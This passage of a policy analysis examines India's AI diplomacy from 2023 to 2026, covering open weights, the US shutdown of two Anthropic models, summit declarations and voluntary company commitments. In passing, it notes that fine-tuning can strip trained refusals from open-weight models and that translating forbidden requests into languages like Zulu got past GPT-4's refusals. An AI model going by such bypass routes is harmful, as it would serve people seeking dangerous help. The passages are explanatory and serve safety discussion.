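Modi made a more ambitious argument for openness at the New Delhi summit. He said that some countries and companies treat AI as a "strategic asset" to develop confidentially, but that India thinks differently. In the speech, published on PMIndia, he argued that when code is open, "millions of young minds can make them safer and better". He asked the audience to develop AI as a "Global Common Good".

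This argument comes from ordinary open-source software, where anyone can read a program, find a mistake and correct it. It applies only partly to AI. With open weights, anyone can download the trained model, but they cannot find its mistakes by reading its billions of numbers. They can still test the model or train it further in Tamil or Swahili, which is probably most of the benefit for the Global South. To trace a fault to its source, they would also need the training code and information about the data. Modi spoke of "codes" and did not say whether weights alone would be enough.

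Sharing a model also doesn't provide the computing power to run it. Ten thousand hospitals can copy the same weights, but hospitals that share a GPU have to divide its capacity.

India does not seem to require openness from the companies it supports. The government has picked 20 proposals for foundation models, and the applicants keep the intellectual property, according to ANI. The finished models include two from the start-up Sarvam AI, with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). An owner can still publish a model's weights under a licence, and Sarvam said when it unveiled the two models that it planned to open-source them. But each company makes that decision itself, and Modi could make sharing code a condition of the subsidy if he wanted it to be the rule.

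### The shutdown before Evian

At the G7 in June 2026, Modi made a narrower request than in his February speech, asking that democracies have access to frontier models. The immediate cause was that Anthropic had been offering Claude Mythos Preview, a model that finds security flaws in software, to selected organisations. A few Indian organisations had access by 8 June, according to Free Press Journal's *Few Indian Entities Get Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI Model*, and the programme had already found over 10,000 flaws worldwide.

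On 12 June the US government barred all foreign nationals from two newer Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order included Anthropic's foreign employees, so the company had to switch both models off for every customer, as Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026) reports. Modi did not name the models when he spoke at Evian on 17 June, but the German broadcaster DW placed his call among the reactions to the ban.

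Modi said that "no country can be truly secure in cyberspace unless all countries are secure", which is an argument for giving every country access, but he asked for access for "democratic nations". The best argument for this narrower request is that a model that finds flaws for a defender will also find them for an attacker, so the supplier has to trust the user. Modi did not make that argument, and "democratic" is a rough test of who can be trusted with such a tool.

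The G7 discussed a scheme to let "trusted partners", either countries or companies, use the models for cyber defence. According to a report carried by Euronext, Macron argued that wider access was in Washington's interest because nobody would buy American AI that might be shut off at any moment. The Next Web's *G7 leaders weigh a ‘trusted partners’ route to America’s top AI models* reports that nothing had been agreed at the time of the summit.

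India then sought a promise of its own. In *US assures India over AI ‘kill switch’ as ‘Pax Silica’ expands*, Seth (2026) quotes S. Krishnan of the IT ministry as saying American officials had assured him that access, "once it is provided, will not be cut off". This assurance covers access India already has but does not oblige Washington to let India have the next model.

The United States lifted the ban on 30 June after a Commerce Department review, according to Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026). Two weeks later, India was still negotiating for Mythos. Its cybersecurity agency was meanwhile testing software with substitutes that had about 60–70% of Mythos's capabilities, according to IANS's *India Seeks Anthropic's Mythos AI for Cybersecurity Boost* (2026). A model that good would be enough for advice on crops, but the gap matters more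 in cyber defence because an attacker with the better model can find flaws that the defender's model missed.

The shutdown strengthened the case in India for relying less on American companies. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic's model shutdown just handed India's sovereign AI movement its strongest argument*, describes calls to embrace open-source models and proposals for a $5 billion annual fund, several times the AI mission's entire budget. According to Rakshit Kumar in *Govt To Double Down On Indigenous AI Infra Development*, the government began planning domestically controlled computing infrastructure.

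### Open weights and terrorists

A model that Indian engineers had downloaded would have kept working on 12 June. That is a strong argument for open weights, but it also makes them dangerous. Modi warned in 2023 about terrorists getting AI-equipped weapons, and in Johannesburg he wanted to ban the use of AI for terrorism. A company can close a terrorist's account on its own servers, but it cannot disable a model he has downloaded. Even if the company trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, someone with the weights can often undo that with modest further training.

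Modi's best reply would be that a developer can remove the dangerous knowledge before release. The Chinese company Moonshot did something like this in October 2026, when it removed cyberattack material from the training data for its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro. This should be harder to reverse than a trained refusal, since an attacker has to teach the model what it never learned. The defence is still partial, because a capable model can work out some of the missing material from general programming knowledge, and a determined group can supply the rest.

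Filtering would also not give India what it wanted at Evian. The Indian government wanted Mythos because it is very good at finding security flaws. A model without that skill is safer to publish but less useful to the people defending a power grid. The two speeches are consistent only if most AI is open and the most dangerous models go only to vetted users. This would be a reasonable policy, but Modi has not proposed it or said which models he would restrict.

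### Who writes the rules

By September Modi was asking for more than access. At the BRICS summit he described world governance as a "pyramid of privilege", in which those at the top make decisions and countries at the bottom live with the results. He said the Global South was among the first to suffer in a global crisis but sat "in the back row of decision-making", according to IANS. The June shutdown fits this description well, since a decision by officials in Washington left users everywhere without two models overnight.

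It is less clear that equal participation would have prevented it. The order was an American export control, and no BRICS text binds the United States. An international agreement could have required at most something like a notice period or an exemption for hospitals and power companies, and only if Washington had signed it.

The Tribune doubts that speeches and summits give India much influence. It argues that the rules for AI will depend on who controls computing power, sets evaluation standards and writes the terms of government purchases. It cites an estimate that about $3 billion could give developing countries meaningful access to computing, less than three times what India has budgeted for itself. India is weak on computing power but potentially strong on purchasing. If it refused to buy any model that outsiders could not audit, companies that want a market of over 1.4 billion people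 would have to respond, as Google did with UPI.

### National control and shared data

Foreign minister S. Jaishankar told the UN General Assembly on 26 September 2026 that countries should be free to create their own AI models to suit their national priorities. Speakers from other countries warned against leaving control of AI with a few governments and companies, according to Prokerala's *India backs sovereign AI models at UN* (2026). Malaysia's foreign minister said the Global South could not simply become "a destination for data centres while decisions about AI are made elsewhere". Germany's foreign minister wanted common safety requirements for the most capable models.

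Jaishankar's principle and the German proposal could conflict. If a country may build whatever model suits its priorities, it may also decide that a foreign safety test does not suit them. Aviation, Modi's favourite precedent, offers the best answer. The 1944 treaty behind the world's aviation rules begins by recognising each state's complete sovereignty over its airspace, and those states still accept common standards. But a country would have much more trouble keeping out a model its citizens can download than refusing an unsafe aircraft permission to land.

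Data is the harder case because two of Modi's aims can conflict. In February he asked in a single suggestion for AI training to respect "data sovereignty" and to rest on a "trusted global data framework". If India, Bangladesh and Vietnam each had photographs of diseased rice and kept them at home, for example, each would get a worse model than they could have built together. The datasets Modi wanted in Paris would also have gaps wherever a government refused to share its data.

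One partial solution is for each country to train a shared model on its own computers and send out only the changes to the model, so the photographs never leave the country. This works reasonably well for photographs of rice but is riskier for medical records, because an attacker can sometimes recover pieces of the training data from a model.

India has also considered letting AI companies train on copyrighted Indian material if they pay royalties, as proposed in a working paper Mishra describes. Google could afford the royalties, but a small developer in Kenya or Bangladesh might not be able to, and Modi says he wants AI to reach those countries too.

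## What other governments agreed to

Other governments have accepted Modi's broad aims, especially wider access to AI, but very few of his specific rules. Between September 2023 and September 2026, they adopted seven relevant texts at the G20, GPAI, BRICS and the AI summits. None is legally binding, and the text with the most signatories is among the weakest.

### From a speech to an agreed text

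The host country's officials write a first draft and send it to the other members. Each leader's negotiator, known as a sherpa, puts square brackets around any wording they dispute. The sherpas then meet, often for months, to agree on the bracketed wording. Because these forums work by consensus, one government can usually get a sentence deleted or softened by refusing to accept it.

Suppose Indian officials wrote that members "will test frontier models before release". The American negotiator might refuse, and the group might settle on "recognising the importance of testing, where appropriate". Every government can accept the second version because it requires nothing of them.

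Most of this work is done before the leaders speak. Amitabh Kant, India's G20 sherpa in 2023, said the paragraphs on Ukraine alone had taken more than 200 hours and 15 drafts. India held more than 400 meetings in 30 cities for its 2026 chairmanship of BRICS, according to the declaration as printed in El Ciudadano's *BRICS New Delhi Declaration 2026 (Full version english)* (2026).

Modi made both of his main G20 proposals on AI the day after leaders had adopted each summit's declaration, too late for his speeches to affect the text. He asked for "Responsible Human-Centric AI governance" on 10 September 2023 and proposed his "global compact" in Johannesburg on 23 November 2025. His negotiators may have raised the same ideas earlier.

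### One sentence in Paris and Rio

In Paris in February 2025, Modi called for a joint effort on AI governance. Five months later, BRICS leaders adopted a statement on AI that included a sentence very similar to his.

| Part of the sentence | Modi in Paris | BRICS leaders in Rio |
|---|---|---|
| The effort | "collective global efforts" | "A collective global effort" |
| What it should establish | "governance and standards" | "an AI governance" |
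| The aims | "uphold our shared values, address risks, and build trust" | "upholds our shared values, addresses risks, builds trust" |
| Additions | None | Access, capacity building and "the United Nations at its core" |

The same three aims appear in the same order, so the two sentences probably have a common origin. Brazil chaired BRICS that year and its officials were in charge of the draft, so Modi's office did not necessarily write the BRICS version. An Indian negotiator may have offered them the Paris wording, or a Brazilian official may have borrowed it from a published speech. Both sentences could also come from an older document, since diplomats often write about "shared values" and "trust". Confirming the origin would require the successive drafts.

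Modi's sentence did not mention the United Nations, but the BRICS leaders put it at the centre. Whoever supplied the original wording, other members evidently had their own ideas about who should be in charge.

There is a somewhat stronger case that India drafted another phrase, which appeared in statements from two meetings it chaired. The G20 leaders put their 2023 paragraph on AI under a heading about using it "for Good and for All". In September 2025, BRICS foreign ministers wrote that AI should serve "for good and for all", according to SAnews' *BRICS calls for inclusive global AI governance* (2025).

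### Seven texts in three years

| Adopted | Text | Who accepted it | Main content on AI | Missing from Modi's requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 September 2023 | G20 New Delhi declaration | All G20 members | A "pro-innovation" approach; more talks on international governance | A new framework |
| 13 December 2023 | GPAI New Delhi declaration | 28 countries and the EU, without China | Fairer access to computing and data | The deadline; testing protocols |
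| 11 February 2025 | Paris statement | About 60 signatories, without the US and UK | Open, inclusive and sustainable AI | Detailed common standards |
| 6 July 2025 | BRICS statement on AI | BRICS members | Guidelines for non-military AI, with the UN at the centre | Testing before release; watermarks |
| 22 November 2025 | G20 Johannesburg declaration | G20 members, without the US and Argentina | AI for development, especially in Africa | The global compact and its bans |
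| 19 February 2026 | New Delhi declaration on AI Impact | 90 countries and two organisations | Voluntary platforms and principles | Oversight, audits and labels |
| 12 September 2026 | BRICS New Delhi declaration | BRICS members | AI as an opportunity for growth and development | Binding duties |

The 2023 G20 text is stronger than its reputation. The leaders wrote that governments must address human rights, transparency, accountability, regulation, safety, human oversight and bias, and both the United States and China agreed. They also promised a "regulatory/governance approach", where the slash looks like a compromise between negotiators who wanted different words. But the leaders reaffirmed the G20's 2019 AI principles, and the next day Modi said it was time to go beyond them.

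GPAI ministers adopted their declaration the day after Modi demanded a framework "within a given time limit". There was reportedly some disagreement with the United States. The ministers did not take up his deadline. Seven months later, GPAI merged with the AI work of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies.

The Paris statement was also non-binding, yet the United States and Britain both declined to sign it. In his speech there, Vice President JD Vance warned against excessive regulation. The British government, by contrast, objected that the text offered too little practical clarity on global governance and did not deal properly with national security.

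The 2025 BRICS statement comes closest to Modi's list. The leaders wanted humans to keep "ultimate authority and oversight", independent audits for bias, open-source development and tools to flag fake content quickly. They also called for a "prudent approach" to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most mental work. The flagging tools fall short of the content standards Modi had requested in Rio because they do not record who made a video.

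BRICS leaders limited these guidelines to civilian AI and left each country to apply them through its own laws or any applicable international framework. They also warned that the growing number of governance initiatives could worsen existing inequalities.

The Trump administration boycotted the G20 summit in Johannesburg, and Argentina declined to endorse the declaration. The other leaders adopted it on the first day. South Africa used its G20 presidency to promote an AI for Africa initiative, which fits Modi's argument about access better than his argument about rules.

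### The New Delhi declaration of February 2026

India had the most control over the declaration, since it hosted the summit and chose the themes. India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) has published the full text. The declaration has seven pillars, called *chakras*, each with at least one voluntary product.

| Pillar | Product | What the governments do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Democratising AI resources | A Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI | "Take note" |
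| Economic growth and social good | A Global AI Impact Commons, for copying successful uses of AI | "Take note" |
| Secure and trusted AI | A Trusted AI Commons, with shared tools, benchmarks and guidance | "Recognize" |
| Science | A network of AI-for-science institutions | "Take note" |
| Social empowerment | A platform for exchanging experience | "Take note" |
| Human capital | Principles for retraining workers and a workforce playbook | "Take note" |
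| Resilience, innovation and efficiency | Principles for efficient AI and an infrastructure playbook | "Recognize" the principles, "take note" of the playbook |

In 2001, the UN General Assembly confirmed that "takes note of" expresses neither approval nor disapproval. A summit does not have to follow the Assembly's usage, but diplomats know it well. By that convention, the 90 governments that endorsed the declaration gave no opinion on most of its contents.

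The declaration's vocabulary also differs greatly from Modi's. It uses "voluntary" ten times but never uses "governance", "risk", "safety", "ethical" or "human-centric". Its closest phrase to "human-centric" is that AI should "serve humanity". In news coverage, however, Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026) linked the text to Modi's "human-centric AI vision", and Nolan's *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) described its principles as human-centric.

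Modi presented his five MANAV principles on the date of the declaration, and two of them clearly appear in it. The governments promised to respect national sovereignty and wanted AI to be affordable and accessible. They did not include the "robust oversight" he wanted under accountable governance, or his demand that AI be verifiable. They came closest when they recognised the importance of "appropriate policy frameworks that enable innovation".

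They also endorsed open-source applications only "where appropriate", on the same day that Modi told the summit open code would make AI safer.

### Counting the endorsers

Published counts of the endorsers range from 86 to 92, partly because governments kept joining and partly because some counts include organisations. IT minister Ashwini Vaishnaw announced 86 countries and two international organisations on 21 February, and Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) used the same figures. News On AIR's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026) correctly gave the total as 88 countries and organisations, but Deccan Chronicle's headline described all 88 as countries.

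A few days later the total was 89 countries and the EU, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026). Vikaspedia, an Indian government information portal, gives a total of 91 countries and organisations in its *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*. The foreign ministry's list has since reached 92 entries: 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency.

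Russia and Ukraine both endorsed the declaration, as did Iran and Israel. All 27 EU states endorsed it, but only 12 of Africa's 54 countries did. South Africa and Nigeria did not, nor did Pakistan. These governments didn't necessarily object, since some may not have sent a delegation or may not have got round to endorsing it. Still, India presented this as the Global South's summit, and Europe is much better represented than Africa among the endorsers.

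### What the companies promised

India also announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, a voluntary agreement with AI companies. The participants include leading foreign developers and, from India, Sarvam, BharatGen, Gnani.ai and Soket, according to IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South*.

The companies promised to publish anonymised, combined data on how people use their systems, so that governments can study the effects on jobs and productivity. They also promised to do more to test their models in languages and cultures that the industry has neglected.

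The first promise required little new work from the largest developers, since Anthropic and OpenAI had both published studies of this kind in 2025. The promise could still help a labour ministry in a country without good figures on AI use, provided the companies break the data down by country.

The second promise also matters for safety, because a model's safeguards can be weaker in languages its developers rarely test. In 2023, researchers at Brown University translated forbidden requests into Zulu and other less common languages and often got past GPT-4's refusals. An Indian company that tests a model in Odia or Santali may therefore find safety problems as well as language errors.

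The companies promised nothing in New Delhi about dangerous abilities. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies had agreed to publish the level of risk they considered intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risk below that level. Perrigo (2026), in *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says*, notes that the New Delhi commitments did not openly mention earlier summits' attempts to coordinate on AI risks. The Seoul promises still stood, but India passed up a chance to ask whether the companies had kept them. Asking would have been a modest first step towards the testing protocols Modi proposed in 2023.

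### The American endorsement

On 20 February, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science and technology office, told the summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI." A day later, the Indian government announced that the United States had endorsed the declaration.

These positions are compatible. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) suggests that Washington may be open to voluntary cooperation while opposing binding international rules and new governing bodies. The declaration never mentions governance, which supports this reading, since a government that rejects global governance can still endorse it.

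Kratsios made a different offer to countries worried about depending on others. They could build their own AI on top of American technology. He said of the infrastructure American companies would provide, "They build it; it's yours." Brookings describes several new programmes to support this, including export finance and a technology corps within the Peace Corps. Four months later, the US order that shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5 exposed a weakness in the offer, since a country can own the data centre and still lose access to the model.

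India still accepted part of the American offer. Nolan reports that during the summit it joined Pax Silica, a US-led alliance for secure chip supply chains that is meant to counter Chinese AI. China sent hardly anyone to New Delhi during its New Year holiday, but it also endorsed the declaration. This was a diplomatic success for Modi, though it also suggests that the declaration required little of the United States or China.

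### The critics and the case for a weak text

Nolan objects that the declaration ignores the concentration of computing power, data and expertise. The United States and China control roughly 90% of the world's AI computing infrastructure, and a call for fair access does not change that. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, made the harsher argument to Perrigo that so few countries produce frontier AI that nothing forces them to coordinate with anyone else.

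The declaration also omitted subjects that delegates took seriously. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, told Nolan that people had discussed child safety, national security and loss of control in the corridors with more urgency than ever. The declaration left out even the two that Modi had raised on stage, child safety when he asked for "child-safe" AI and loss of control when he told the paper clip story.

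Alanoca and Okolo (2026), in *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?*, blame the influence of companies. They write that the organisers kept civil society groups out of the main discussions on the day the technology executives spoke, and put the only all-women panel in a distant room during the last session. The dates also clashed with the Lunar New Year and the start of Ramadan. This is a serious complaint about a summit that promised "democratization", but better access might not have changed the declaration, because governments negotiated it and any of them could have resisted stronger language.

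Defenders can reply that only a voluntary text could bring in both the United States and China. Some critics partly agree. The computer scientist Stuart Russell told Nolan it was a good sign that there were any commitments at all, and he hoped they would lead to binding agreements.

The reply is probably right about 2026, but it does not explain why the text had so little substance. The United States refused to sign the Paris statement even though that was voluntary too, so India seems to have needed a text that was weak in content as well as non-binding. It had not needed this in 2023, when both powers accepted a G20 paragraph on regulation, safety and human oversight. In between, the American administration had changed and Modi had become keener to attract investment. Nolan reports that Vaishnaw expected more than $200 billion of investment within two years, which gave India little reason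 to quarrel with the investors' government.

Britain's endorsement is harder to explain on principle, because the declaration does not address global governance. Britain had earlier refused to sign the Paris statement partly because it contained too little on that subject.

### BRICS, the United Nations and Washington

BRICS had already settled on similar language about AI before its leaders met in September 2026. In May, its foreign ministers discussed how AI could support growth and sustainable development and the need for wider access to AI resources, according to The Mainstream's *BRICS outlines major digital strategy focused on AI, cybersecurity and connectivity* (2026). India issued the text from that meeting as a chair's statement, which a host can use when members do not agree on everything.

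The BRICS leaders' declaration recognises AI's "immense opportunities" for growth and sustainable development (Zhang, 2026, *BRICS leaders adopt joint declaration at summit in New Delhi*). The leaders also called for developing countries to have more say in global decisions. This is close to Modi's appeal for the Global South to become a "rule-shaper", but they were referring to international institutions in general. China takes over the chair in 2027 and will have its own priorities, since it proposed a world AI cooperation organisation in July 2025.

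India has supported the United Nations as the place to agree on rules. Its junior foreign minister called the UN the appropriate forum in July 2026, at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. The General Assembly had created the Dialogue and a scientific panel of 40 experts a year earlier. The panel is fairly similar to the oversight body Ursula von der Leyen suggested in 2023. The panel can report on the evidence and governments can discuss its findings at the Dialogue, but neither body can make rules.

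The UN is a sensible choice for India, because every country has a seat there and BRICS had already agreed to put it at the centre of AI governance. It is also the kind of forum that Kratsios rejected. Modi can therefore get American support for a text that leaves out governance, or BRICS support for governance under the UN, but he has not yet found a text that both the US and BRICS will support.

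The US government has since become more open to supervising AI at home. On 3 December 2026 the White House said that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, would form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The companies had signed a voluntary accord with President Trump in September.

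Trump has not extended this to international rules. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). A year earlier, Modi had asked the G20 for AI systems that outsiders could audit. Several of the most important developers may soon have outside auditors, but through a deal between the US government and the companies.
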